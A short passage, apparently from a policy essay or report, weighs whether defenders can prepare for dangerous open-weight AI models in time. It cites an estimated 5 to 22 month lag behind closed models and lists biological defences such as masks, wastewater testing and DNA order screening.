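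Giving defenders time therefore still works only where they can put defences in place before the models spread. Organisations that control their own software and install updates promptly can often do this against hacking. Hospitals with old scanners often cannot, and neither can anyone who would need a new vaccine. Defending in time has also become harder. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI that open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. A defence that takes a year would have been ready in time for tasks with a lag longer than that, but not with a lag of 4 to 7 months.

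Some biological defences work even when the virus is unknown. Within a few months, governments could stockpile good masks, expand wastewater testing for unfamiliar germs and require DNA suppliers to screen orders. Building spare vaccine factories and improving ventilation in public buildings would take years, so governments would have to start well before any model had the dangerous ability. If they have not started by then, the remaining way to gain time is to delay the release of the first open-weight model with that ability.
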